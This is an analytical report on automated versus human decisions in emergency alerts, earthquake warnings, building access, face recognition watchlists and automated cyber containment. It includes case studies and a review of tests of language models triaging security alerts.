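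The officials had marked the right area, but according to Insurance Journal's (2025) report on Garcia's investigation, the location was not saved to IPAWS, the federal channel that carries local alerts to phones. Genasys, which supplied the county's software, thought a network disruption might be responsible. In an April 2025 letter, however, Los Angeles County (2025) said that Genasys had traced the problem to version 2 of its user interface and that nobody had been able to reproduce it. Both explanations could be true, since a lost connection can expose a fault that normally stays hidden, but it is hard to be sure that an error nobody can reproduce will not happen again.

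Human approval could not have prevented this, because the officials approved a correct alert and the system sent a different one. According to the Long Beach Post, Genasys did not notify the county that the polygon outlining the target area was missing. Without it, the alert went to the whole county. A safer default would have been to hold the message and ask the operator to redraw the area. Holding it without telling the operator would also have been dangerous, because the people near the fire would have received no warning.

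The county sent a correction within 20 minutes, but over the following days it received reports that some phones were still displaying alerts when no message was active. Genasys has since added safeguards. In a May 2025 report, the Office of Rep. Robert Garcia blamed software failures, vague wording and a lack of federal standards. Naming the affected area in the alert would have reduced the harm without any change to the software, because people outside that area could have ignored the message.

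Genasys complained that the investigation left out how much its software had sped up evacuation notices. The company has an interest in making that point, but it is a fair one. An official who had to contact each household separately would make fewer county-wide mistakes, but would also reach far fewer people in time.

Two days earlier, warnings had come late in the Eaton Fire. The fire started in the hills above Altadena on the evening of 7 January, and officials did not order the western part of the town to evacuate until after 3 am. County supervisors commissioned the consulting firm McChrystal Group to review the county's alert systems, decisions and public messages in the Eaton and Palisades fires. The firm's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found that a lack of resources and outdated policies for sending emergency alerts had delayed evacuation warnings, according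 to Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025).

Commanders also had a poor view of the fire. According to Los Angeles County's synopsis of the review, high winds kept fixed-wing aircraft from assessing it, and all aircraft could fly for only the first 30 minutes after they were mobilised. Commanders therefore relied more on reports from people on the ground.

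Fire department staff in Altadena recalled making a suggestion to the unified command, the joint leadership of the response, a little before midnight. In an amendment to the review, McChrystal Group (2026) added that field staff had texted the command at 11:30 and 11:32 pm. The evacuation order for west Altadena came more than three hours later. The amendment left the review's findings unchanged, but the messages matter to anyone designing such a system because they show that field staff could reach the command well before the order.

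It is harder to show that authority was unclear in the LA County fires than at Parkland. Fox 11's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* reports that the review found a gap in policy over who should send residents stand-alone advice on preparing for extreme weather. That gap concerns messages sent before a fire, and does not show that officials were unsure who could order an evacuation. The article also reports that communications left out information such as the names and locations of evacuation zones.

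The two failures need different fixes. The Kenneth alert needed a check after the official approved it and before it went to phones. More reliable sending software would not have helped West Altadena, where the decision to evacuate had to come earlier.

### Seconds before the shaking

Earthquake early warning leaves no time for a human decision near the source. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, stronger ones. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) system on the West Coast, detects the fast waves, estimates the earthquake's size and location, and sends alerts ahead of the strong shaking.

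The strong waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. If an alert goes out 6 seconds after an earthquake starts, a town 50 kilometres away has about

50 ÷ 3.5 − 6 ≈ 8 seconds

of warning, less the time it takes to deliver the message. If a seismologist spent 30 seconds checking the alert first, the shaking would already have reached everyone within about 125 kilometres, the people who need the warning most.

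Machines act on earthquake warnings without human approval. The trains of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, slow down automatically, and some fire stations open their doors so that the shaking cannot jam them shut with the engines inside. Phone alerts tell people to drop, take cover and hold on. These actions do little harm if there is no earthquake, and people can reverse them within minutes. An automatic order to leave every building would be much worse, because people could be on the stairs or beneath falling masonry when the shaking arrived.

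On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert falsely warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. The alert went out through the federal wireless system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. Aletihad reports that phones buzzed in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away. USGS geophysicist Yaareb Altaweel said he knew of no earlier false alert like it. ShakeAlert had previously exaggerated the size or depth of real earthquakes, and the seismologist on duty corrected those errors at once.

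USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. The software misread data from five seismometers as an earthquake. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up noise in a town. The software's safeguards against such false signals were insufficient.

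Requiring several sensors to agree is a strong safeguard only if they fail for separate reasons. Suppose each of three stations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at any moment. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three give one at once is 1 in a billion. If the false readings come from a connection all three share, the chance may be close to 1 in 1,000. The positive alarm sequence has the same weakness. It treats another detector's activation as confirmation, but dust or stage fog could trip both. A sensor that responds to something else, such as heat, would give more independent confirmation.

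In a letter to the USGS, lawmakers wrote that the false alert had confused the public and emergency managers, and questioned the criteria for sending alerts (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). The USGS plans to change how the software recognises false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast. Keeping it fast is sensible near the source, where waiting for a person to check would make the alert too late to be useful. But strong waves from Carson City would take over a minute to reach San Francisco. In principle, the software could use some of that time to check whether stations in between had also recorded shaking before alerting people there.

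### Forecasts, routes and the order itself

Machine learning could help with evacuation without giving the order. It could forecast where a fire will spread, estimate how long a neighbourhood needs to leave, or suggest routes that avoid smoke and traffic. People can check these outputs against what later happens. An evacuation order is harder to evaluate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

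Suppose a district needs three hours to empty, and a model estimates a 20% chance that fire will arrive within four hours. A more accurate forecast would not settle whether to order everyone out, because that also depends on how many residents need help to move, whether they would be driving through smoke at night, and whether their cars would block the road for a neighbouring district in greater danger.

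Routing also involves choices about who leaves first. Software that minimises the total time to empty a city might leave one remote street until last. Officials should decide before a fire whether that is acceptable, then let the software calculate the routes. They also need a quick way to correct a route, because people may follow bad directions, as participants followed the robot in Robinette and colleagues' staged fire.

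Recent tests are a reason for caution about letting a video model trigger an evacuation order directly. Zhao and colleagues tested models on accident videos, and the models gave many false or badly timed warnings. The study did not cover building or wildfire evacuations, but if people had to leave a building at every such warning, they would soon ignore the alarm.

For wildfires, a veto window could work better than either a fully automatic order or the current system, which depends on someone deciding to act. Officials would agree in advance on triggers for each zone, such as a fire crossing a particular ridge or two field officers recommending evacuation. When a trigger occurred, the software would prepare a message and start a countdown of perhaps ten minutes. If no official responded, it would send a warning to get ready. An order to leave would still need an official's approval. In west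 Altadena, such a rule could have turned advice from the field into at least a warning, if someone had entered that advice into the system.

Automatic warnings would need limits that the Kenneth alert lacked. The software should block any warning without a valid map area, name the place in the text, and require a person to confirm any message that would reach far more people than the zone contains. The triggers would also need to work without aircraft, since the winds that spread a fire fastest may also keep aircraft on the ground.

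Buildings should keep automatic evacuation for fire, because waiting for an absent guard can kill people and an unnecessary evacuation rarely does. The control room should have loudspeakers that people can hear in the corridors, and the authority to replace the fire alarm with a different instruction when it has evidence of an attacker or a gas cloud. It should also name who may give that instruction on each shift, and let any member of staff who sees a gun call a lockdown without asking first.

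## Who should decide who may enter and who is kept out?

Access decisions are far more common than evacuation decisions, and machines already make nearly all of them. When an employee holds a badge to a reader, the access control system looks up the number, checks whether its holder may use that door at that hour, and, if so, releases the lock. No operator in the control room approves each request, because there are too many to review by hand. In an office where 2,000 people each pass four readers a day, an operator who spent 10 seconds on each request would need more than 22 hours to review one day's worth.

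Few people mind when a badge reader decides who may enter, because a manager wrote the rule in advance and a wrong refusal usually means no more than a walk to the reception desk. But a badge doesn't prove that the person holding it is its owner. Face recognition can check the person as well, and it supports two different decisions: whether the person at the door is who they claim to be, and whether somebody in a crowd is on a watchlist, a list of people the system's owner wants to find. A third decision, whether to break the normal rule in an emergency, depends very little on face recognition.

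### One photo or thousands

To check a claimed identity, the software compares the face at the door with the single photo on file for that badge, which is called one-to-one matching. It gives the pair a similarity score and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold. A false match treats two different people as the same person, and a false non-match treats two pictures of one person as different people. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so setting it means choosing between admitting more impostors and turning away more staff.

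Watchlists need one-to-many matching, which compares each face with every photo on the list. Every extra photo is another chance of a coincidental resemblance. If f is the false match rate for one pair, N is the number of photos, and the comparisons are independent, then

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of these algorithms. To compare demographic groups in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that f is 0.00003, or 3 false matches in 100,000 pairs. The formula gives these results at that rate.

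| Photos compared with each face | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1 (the photo for one badge) | 0.003% |
| 100 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 (every employee) | 6% |
| 18,000 (about the size of a London police watchlist) | 42% |

An office that replaced badges with face recognition for all 2,000 employees would therefore admit a stranger on about one attempt in 17. With an 18,000-photo watchlist, the same threshold would flag four in ten passers-by who are not on the list. Long lists need a much stricter threshold, so the system misses more of the people on them. The formula is only a guide, because some one-to-many algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons. NIST points out that those algorithms need their own tests.

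One-to-one and one-to-many matching also put different people at risk. In Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*, NIST's Patrick Grother explains that a false negative in a one-to-one search may be only an inconvenience, which a second attempt usually fixes. A false positive in a one-to-many search flags the wrong person for further scrutiny, and that person may never have agreed to take part.

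### How well the tests represent a doorway

The best face recognition algorithms are still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells them, announced that its latest entry came first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots and made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 entry. NIST ran the test, but the company chose which results to announce, and the 40% figure is relative, so it could mean a fall from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

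The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, an older summary of the NIST results, reports that many algorithms correctly accepted 98% to 99% of genuine pairs in every demographic group, at a threshold that limited false matches to 0.03%. At those acceptance rates, 20 to 40 of the 2,000 employees would fail their first attempt each morning. A current algorithm should do better, but a building may keep using an older one for many years. Grother's slides, with data up to 2026, show broad and lasting gains and list the use of old algorithms as a risk.

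Errors differ between groups for two reasons. False non-matches depend strongly on picture quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height captures very tall or short people at an awkward angle. A building manager can often fix these problems with a lamp or a second camera. False matches vary between groups even when the photos are excellent, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to strangers from some groups than from others. Too few training photos of a group can cause this.

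According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, false positive rates are often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served, while absolute differences in performance are often under 1%. Even a tiny absolute difference can matter when the system checks each person against a long list. Suppose an algorithm falsely matches 3 in a million pairs in one group and 300 in a million in another. If it compared a stranger with 2,000 photos of people from the stranger's own group, it would produce a false match 0.6% of the time for the first group and 45% of the time for the second.

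False matches mostly involve people who look alike, so if a group has many members on a watchlist, its innocent members will trigger more false alerts, even if the algorithm compares every pair of faces equally well. Buyers can avoid the worst algorithms, because NIST (2019) found that not every algorithm showed large differences between groups in one-to-many searches, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

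NIST measures false matches between groups on high-quality frontal portraits, and false non-matches by comparing medium-quality photos from airport immigration desks with good reference portraits. A staff entrance where people stop and look at the camera is a lot like an immigration desk, but at a shop door customers walk past the camera looking at their phones, and the watchlist photo may be a still from another security camera. A shop should therefore expect worse results than the NIST rankings imply, and would have to test the system at its own doors to find out how much worse.

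### Leaving without permission

Neither the operator nor the machine decides whether people may leave, because building codes already settle that question. Under the main American model codes, a person inside an occupied building must normally be able to open an exit door without a key, a tool or special knowledge. Such rules guard against disasters like the 1911 Triangle factory fire in New York, where a locked door helped to trap garment workers and 146 people died.

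Electric locks need a safe state for when the power fails. A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, and a fail-secure lock stays locked. The names cause a lot of confusion because a fail-secure lock on an exit door must still let people out, usually by a mechanical handle on the inside.

| Lock on an exit door, after a power failure | From outside | From inside |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Anyone can enter | Anyone can leave |
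| Fail-secure | Only someone with a key can enter | Anyone can leave by using the handle |

An ordinary electromagnetic lock holds the door only while current flows, so it is fail-safe. Designers usually prefer fail-secure locks for rooms such as a medicine store, where a power cut should not unlock the door.

The codes allow some exceptions. Prisons and certain hospital wards may keep people inside, provided that staff can release them. Some shops and airports use delayed exits, which sound an alarm when somebody pushes the bar and open after 15 seconds, or 30 with official approval. The delay gives a guard a little time to reach a shoplifter, but nobody in the control room can extend it. A fire alarm or a power failure cancels the delay.

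Free exit also limits what a lockdown can do. Software may lock a school's doors to people outside in a second, but under these codes it normally may not lock the children in. The rule lets people leave even if a guard is absent or a program fails, but they may not know whether the corridor is safe, as at Parkland.

### A paramedic at the side door

Entry is harder to decide by a fixed rule, because the person asking to come in may be a rescuer or an intruder. Suppose a researcher collapses on the fourth floor of a locked building at 2:10 a.m., and a colleague calls an ambulance. Eight minutes later, a woman in a paramedic's uniform, with no badge for the building, presses the intercom at the side door.

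The access control system can only refuse her. One-to-one matching has no photo to compare with her face, and searching the staff list would merely confirm that she isn't on it. Her absence from a watchlist is hardly evidence that she is a paramedic. Most of the useful information lies elsewhere, and an operator could gather it in this order:

1. Check whether anyone in the building has asked for help. A matching call is strong evidence, since an impostor would have to know about the collapse.
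2. If nobody has told the control room, telephone the ambulance service on a number already on file and ask whether it has sent a crew. A number supplied by the visitor would prove nothing.
3. Open the outer door only, and send a guard to meet her and take her to the patient.
4. Record who opened the door and why, and check afterwards that she has left.

A uniform is weak evidence of who someone is. In 2011, the gunman Anders Breivik reached the Norwegian island of Utøya by ferry while dressed as a police officer.

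The decision is hard when a woman at the door says she is a paramedic and the ambulance service doesn't answer the operator's call to confirm it. The operator should let her into the lobby after a short wait, because each minute of delay could kill the patient if she is genuine, and the guard can keep her in the lobby if she is an impostor. The operator should not let her into a laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens. The building's owner should decide these limits beforehand, since the operator will have no time to negotiate them.

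A veto window works well for a fire alarm but badly for door access. If the door opened automatically whenever nobody answered the intercom for a minute, any burglar could get in by waiting. Refusing entry indefinitely is also unacceptable, so the intercom should ring through to a second control room, and the fire service can hold a key to a locked box beside the entrance, as it does at many American buildings. Fire crews can also break down a door, but ambulance crews usually can't.

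This example supports Matusek's view that people should grant access during an emergency, but mainly because the evidence comes from telephone calls and from a guard who can walk to the door. Software could gather some of that evidence. If the ambulance service sent the building a one-time code for each crew, the badge reader could admit the crew under the ordinary badge rule, and the operator would handle only visitors without a code.

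### What happened at Rite Aid

Keeping out a particular person differs from refusing everyone without a badge, especially in a shop, where customers need no permission to enter. The best-documented failure is that of Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. In December 2023, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement that banned the chain for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. The account below is therefore the agency's case, which no court tested at trial.

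From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. Its watchlist contained tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches. Staff acting on them followed and searched customers, told them to leave, accused them in front of friends or family, and called the police. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* adds that staff searched an 11-year-old girl.

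Human involvement gave these customers little protection. Each alert went to an employee before anyone was confronted, but Rite Aid had not adequately trained staff or warned them that the system could be wrong. A later version required employees to report a "bad match", but the company did nothing to make sure they did. It also did not test the technology before using it or track the rate of false matches afterwards.

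Some of the errors would have been obvious to anyone who looked at the alerts together. The system matched customers with people whom staff had added to the list thousands of miles away, and flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. An employee who saw only one alert could not have noticed that. False matches were also more likely in stores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white.

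Besides the ban, the settlement sets rules for any automated biometric security system that Rite Aid uses. The company must tell customers when it adds them to a database or acts against them because of a match, and it must investigate their complaints and reply in writing. It must stop using any such system whose risks it cannot control. These rights are useful, but a written reply comes too late to help a customer whom a guard is escorting out of the shop.

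### Removing the wrong shopper

British shops have since had a different problem, in which staff approached the wrong person even though the software may have been right. In early 2026, three employees at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London confronted Warren Rajah and made him abandon his shopping while other customers watched. *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the company apologised for "human error" and offered him a £75 voucher. Facewatch, which supplies the face recognition system, had no alerts or records about him, according to Digital Watch's *Sainsbury's ejects shopper after facial recognition misidentification*.

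Sainsbury's wrongly ejected a shopper again on 6 August, at its Dulwich store. Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, was at a self-service checkout when security staff told him that Sainsbury's could not serve him because of an incident earlier in the week. They sent him away and told him to contact Facewatch, which confirmed the mistake the next day (Retail Gazette, *Sainsbury's pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*). Sainsbury's suspended the system at the store.

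The company blamed its staff for mishandling a valid alert. Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026) reports the company's claims that the system is 99.98% accurate and that a trained manager must review every potential match. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a definition. If 0.02% of innocent customers trigger an alert, a store with 5,000 customers a day would have about one false alert daily. If 0.02% of alerts are wrong, a store with one alert a day would have a false one about every 14 years.

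Either way, if the alert was valid, the figure does not include what happened to Arnold. The manager may have correctly approved a match between the two pictures, and somebody may then have mistaken Arnold for the person in them. At Kenwood High School, too, the mistake came after a correct review of the pictures. The employee who approaches the customer should carry both pictures and check them against the customer at close range. Shops should also count every wrong removal as a system error, whether the software or an employee made the mistake, because the customer cannot tell which it was.

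### How police officers handle a match

Researchers for Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) watched trained officers compare faces in the control rooms of six live face recognition trials from June 2018. Cameras scanned people in the street, and the officers decided whether each match looked credible. If a match did, colleagues nearby tried to stop the person.

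| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Matches that the researchers could analyse | 42 |
| Matches that officers judged not credible | 16 |
| Matches on which officers decided to act | 26 |
| People lost in the crowd | 4 |
| People stopped who were not the person on the list | 14 |
| People stopped who were | 8 |

The officers' review helped, because 36% of the stops were verifiably correct, compared with only 19% of the matches. But officers still stopped the wrong person nearly two-thirds of the time. If all 16 matches they rejected were false, they filtered out about half of the false matches whose outcome is known. Fussey and Murray criticise inconsistent decisions and a "presumption to intervene", meaning a tendency to stop people.

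Even a correct match could mislead officers, because the list was out of date. They stopped some people over a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for something minor. Better face recognition would not have prevented this.

The technology has improved a great deal since. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October. The rows add up to roughly 4.6 million faces, 2,900 alerts, 1,500 arrests and 17 confirmed false alerts, although a few rows are inconsistent. About 0.6% of alerts were confirmed as false, or one for every 270,000 faces. About 50 more are listed as true but unconfirmed, and counting them all as false would raise the share only to about 2%. The list does not show how many wanted people the system missed.

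A low false alert rate still doesn't make a deployment useful. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false (Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). At the street rate, that many faces would produce about two false alerts, so one was not unusual. The trial produced no true alerts, perhaps because few people on its watchlist passed the cameras.

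The remaining false alerts fall unevenly by race. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the facial recognition system falsely flagged 10 people in the year to September 2025, 8 of whom were Black. Ten is a small number, but even if half of all passers-by had been Black, chance alone would produce 8 or more only about 5% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist may explain part of this, but that would not make the stops any fairer to the people concerned.

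Officers did not stop 4 of those 10 people, and they arrested none of the 10. If they deliberately let the 4 go, they caught about the same share of errors as officers did in the early trials, though the numbers are too small for a firm comparison. A stop can be serious even without an arrest. The South East Londoner reports that police held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. The force later won a court challenge over its use of the technology (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*), but the win does not show that officers handled his stop well.

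Police training in face recognition has not kept up with its use. The British data protection regulator found that the Metropolitan Police does not refresh its training in live face recognition and keeps no official record of who completes it (Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*). The police inspectorate reviewed searches of stored photos across the country and found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. About a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identification, which it does not (Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*).

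Such a mistake can lead to a wrongful arrest. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away. He said the officers who came to interview him knew from the pictures that he was not the suspect. If he is right, a careful look at the same pictures beforehand would have prevented the arrest.

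### Somebody to appeal to

Automated door control is easiest to justify where the rule is clear and a mistake does little harm. A badge reader applies the same rule to the director and the cleaner, whereas a guard may wave through people he knows and question those who look out of place. Readers also respond immediately and can cover every door all night. A machine can therefore decide whether a badge opens a door, and whether a face matches the photo for that badge, as long as anyone it rejects can quickly reach someone who can let them in. The employer should check whether the same people keep having to ask for help.

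Consistency is a weaker argument for watchlists, because the system applies a bad entry consistently too. Fraser Sampson, a former British surveillance camera commissioner and now a director of Facewatch, argues that shops use face recognition to deter thieves and protect their staff, and that for a shop, success means keeping offenders out. Violence against shop workers makes that a fair aim. A door that locked automatically when a listed person approached would spare staff the confrontation, but it could also leave an innocent customer outside with nobody to ask, and perhaps without medicine if the shop is a pharmacy.

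A person should therefore decide whether to exclude someone because of a watchlist match, after comparing the pictures and listening to the customer. For some uses, the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a match. However, Arnold and Thompson both dealt with people on the spot, and this helped them little. The person at the door needs the authority to drop the matter at once, and must not face punishment for letting a doubtful match go. Shops should also test staff with volunteers, some of whom have been added to the watchlist and some of whom only look like those who have.

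Withdrawing an employee's badge falls between these cases. A computer can cancel the badge as soon as the personnel department records a resignation, because a person has already made the decision. Cancelling it because software flags the employee's movements as suspicious is closer to a watchlist match, and should wait for a manager unless the employee is about to enter somewhere dangerous. Employers already let security software suspend computer accounts before anyone has reviewed the case.

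## What happens when software cuts off accounts and computers by itself?

The main argument for letting software act first is that an attack can spread between computers faster than staff can respond. In a hypothetical attack where each infected computer infects one more every ten minutes, one infected computer becomes 64 after an hour and 512 after an hour and a half. If software cuts off the first computer within ten minutes, staff have only that one to clean, instead of the 64 they would have if an analyst spent an hour on another case first.

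Containment means cutting off an account or computer to stop an attack from spreading. Security staff oversee it from a security operations centre, a control room for cyber security.

### One stolen password

Suppose a thief tricks an accounts clerk into typing her password into a fake login page, then uses it at two in the morning.

1. The thief logs in from a country where the clerk has never worked. This is weak evidence of an attack, because she may be on holiday.
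2. A few minutes later, her account starts hiding emails from the bank, and her office computer tries to connect to dozens of other machines.
3. The software links these events because they involve the same person. Together they are much stronger evidence.
4. It disables her account and blocks traffic to and from her computer.
5. An analyst reads the record in the morning. If the attack was real, the analyst resets the password and cleans the computer. If the clerk was working late from a hotel, the analyst restores both.

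Nobody approves the fourth step, so the analyst can shorten the effects of a mistake but cannot prevent it.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company to test the third step, linking related people and machines. Among attacks that crossed several systems, linking raised the share detected from 62% to 81%, with the same signals and at most ten false alarms a day.

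### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

One widely sold product of this kind is automatic attack disruption, part of Microsoft's Defender security software. The feature is on by default, according to the security practitioner Appel. D365Hub's *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender*, a repost of a Microsoft article, argues that some attacks leave so little time and take so much skill to analyse that responding by hand is nearly impossible.

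*Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024) lists seven kinds of attack that trigger an automatic response from Microsoft's software, including ransomware attacks directed by a person, fraud through a hijacked business email account, and logins with guessed passwords. Microsoft explains that the software can disable a user's account or contain a device by blocking its communications. If the account exists both on the company's own servers and in the cloud, the software disables both copies (Appel). It can also contain a computer that does not run Microsoft's security software.

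Each action appears in a log called the Action center. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, staff can release the account or device once they have dealt with the risk and finished investigating. Microsoft says that in the version for smaller businesses, they select the action and choose "Undo".

A company can exempt particular accounts from automatic cutoffs and, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities*, network addresses too. Only senior security administrators may set exemptions, and Microsoft advises against them because they weaken protection. The choice is awkward because attackers often target the accounts a company most needs.

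Microsoft says the feature relies on high-quality signals and its researchers' study of thousands of incidents. The vendor's claim does not include a rate of wrongful containment, and no independent measurement of that rate appears to be public.

Other companies are also moving toward automated containment. In July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber launched an AI agent that it says contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself (SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026)). In a survey reported in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), 91% of security practitioners planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. The article is sponsored content, and plans are weak evidence of what companies will do.

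### A weekend of false lockouts

In April 2025, another Microsoft product, the login manager Entra ID, locked many legitimate users out of their accounts after flagging their passwords as leaked. Administrators were sceptical because the affected accounts had unique passwords, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*.

Many administrators blamed the lockouts on a new feature called MACE Credential Revocation. Ulrich (2025), in the SANS Internet Storm Center's podcast, explained that it automatically locks accounts whose login details have appeared in known breaches, and thought the idea was reasonable. According to SOCRadar's summary, Microsoft instead said that it had mistakenly stored some users' tokens, the digital passes that keep people logged in, and that cancelling them set off false alerts and lockouts for a small percentage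 of users between 4:00 and 9:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April.

That explanation does not seem to cover every case. In *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), an administrator reports finding his account blocked on the Saturday morning, the day before Microsoft's window. He thought the warning was false but recommended changing the password anyway, as the easiest way to unblock the account. The new feature may have caused the earlier lockouts, but the published reports do not establish whether it did.

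Each lockout was fairly easy to reverse, but one fault affected many organisations on the same weekend, whereas an analyst who misjudges an alert usually affects only one. An administrator who cannot log in also cannot reverse a lockout, so a company needs a second way to log in that the software cannot block.

Public reports of automatic containment stopping an essential service, such as a hospital's prescription system, are much harder to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because organisations have little reason to publicise such failures.

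### Five levels of autonomy

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels for dividing this work.

| Level | Who acts | Example from the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything | Analysts read raw logs and block addresses one by one |
| 1 | Software advises and analysts decide | Software scores alerts by severity |
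| 2 | Software prepares actions and waits for approval of critical ones | Software asks before it isolates a critical server |
| 3 | Software handles defined tasks and analysts deal with exceptions | Software isolates compromised computers |
| 4 | Software runs almost everything and analysts audit it | Software contains ransomware and starts the recovery |

Microsoft's attack disruption fits best at Level 3. To place a task on the scale, the framework uses the formula

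autonomy = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T),

where C is the task's complexity, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1. The two λs are weights. Suppose the task is to disable a finance director's account, with complexity 0.5, risk 0.9, trust 0.5 and both weights at 0.5. The result is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Level 2 covers roughly 0.4 to 0.6 and Level 3 roughly 0.7 to 0.8, so this task has no level.

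A more serious problem is that at full trust (T = 1), the result is always 1, however high the risk. The formula would then give software full autonomy even to shut down a hospital's network. It also has no separate term for whether anyone can undo the action.

The framework places blocking a known malicious address at 0.8 to 1.0 and investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw at 0.1 to 0.3. Both ranges are sensible, but Mohsin and colleagues offer no measurements to support them.

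The paper's evidence comes from exercises in which an AI assistant helped defend a simulated port. The share of false alarms fell from 70% to 35%, and the average response time fell from 8 hours to 90 minutes. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The assistant worked mostly at Level 2, so the exercises provide little evidence about Level 3 and none about Level 4. The paper also leaves enterprise-wide containment to people, which is hard to reconcile with its description of Level 4.

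### How well language models sort alerts

Before anyone contains an attack, a person or a program has to decide which alerts are real, a task called triage. Estimates of the share of false alarms vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of AI agents for triage, cites figures from 40% to nearly 99%. The higher figure comes from a qualitative study of analysts' views, so it should not be read as an industry average. For alerts related to companies' use of AI, The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) puts the share at 94.1%.

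Two papers tested language models on alerts for which the researchers already knew the correct answers. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) used two small sets of alerts. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, used a larger set and made the model search the records for evidence itself. Some counts below are calculated from the published rates.

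| Test | System | Attack alerts recognised | Harmless alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 alerts | GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 100 alerts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| 35 alerts | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| 35 alerts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| 1,247 alerts | GPT-4.1, best of five standard methods | 134 of 225 | 1,021 of 1,022 |
| 1,247 alerts | GPT-4.1, the researchers' own design | 218 of 225 | 1,010 of 1,022 |

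*SIR-Bench* (2026), another test of AI investigators, states that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. Those figures do not refer to the alerts the models were tested on, so they cannot show whether the models are better than people.

GPT-5 made no mistakes on 80 harmless alerts, which looks excellent, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 4%. At that rate, a centre that receives thousands of alerts a day could have a hundred or more false alarms daily.

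The five standard methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, partly because the model often treated an empty search as a sign of safety. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when they found something. Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

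The researchers' own design splits the work among separate agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. Closing an alert requires a stronger case than passing it to an analyst.

This design missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but the test was easier than it looks because two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have beaten the new design, missing five attack alerts and raising no false alarms. Nobody would know to use that filter in advance, and it would work badly wherever such errors are usually harmless. The result therefore shows little about whether the design can tell an attack from a harmless event that looks like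 one.

Canale's simulation is a better test of Hill's recommendation to close routine alarms automatically. The language models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they removed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected.

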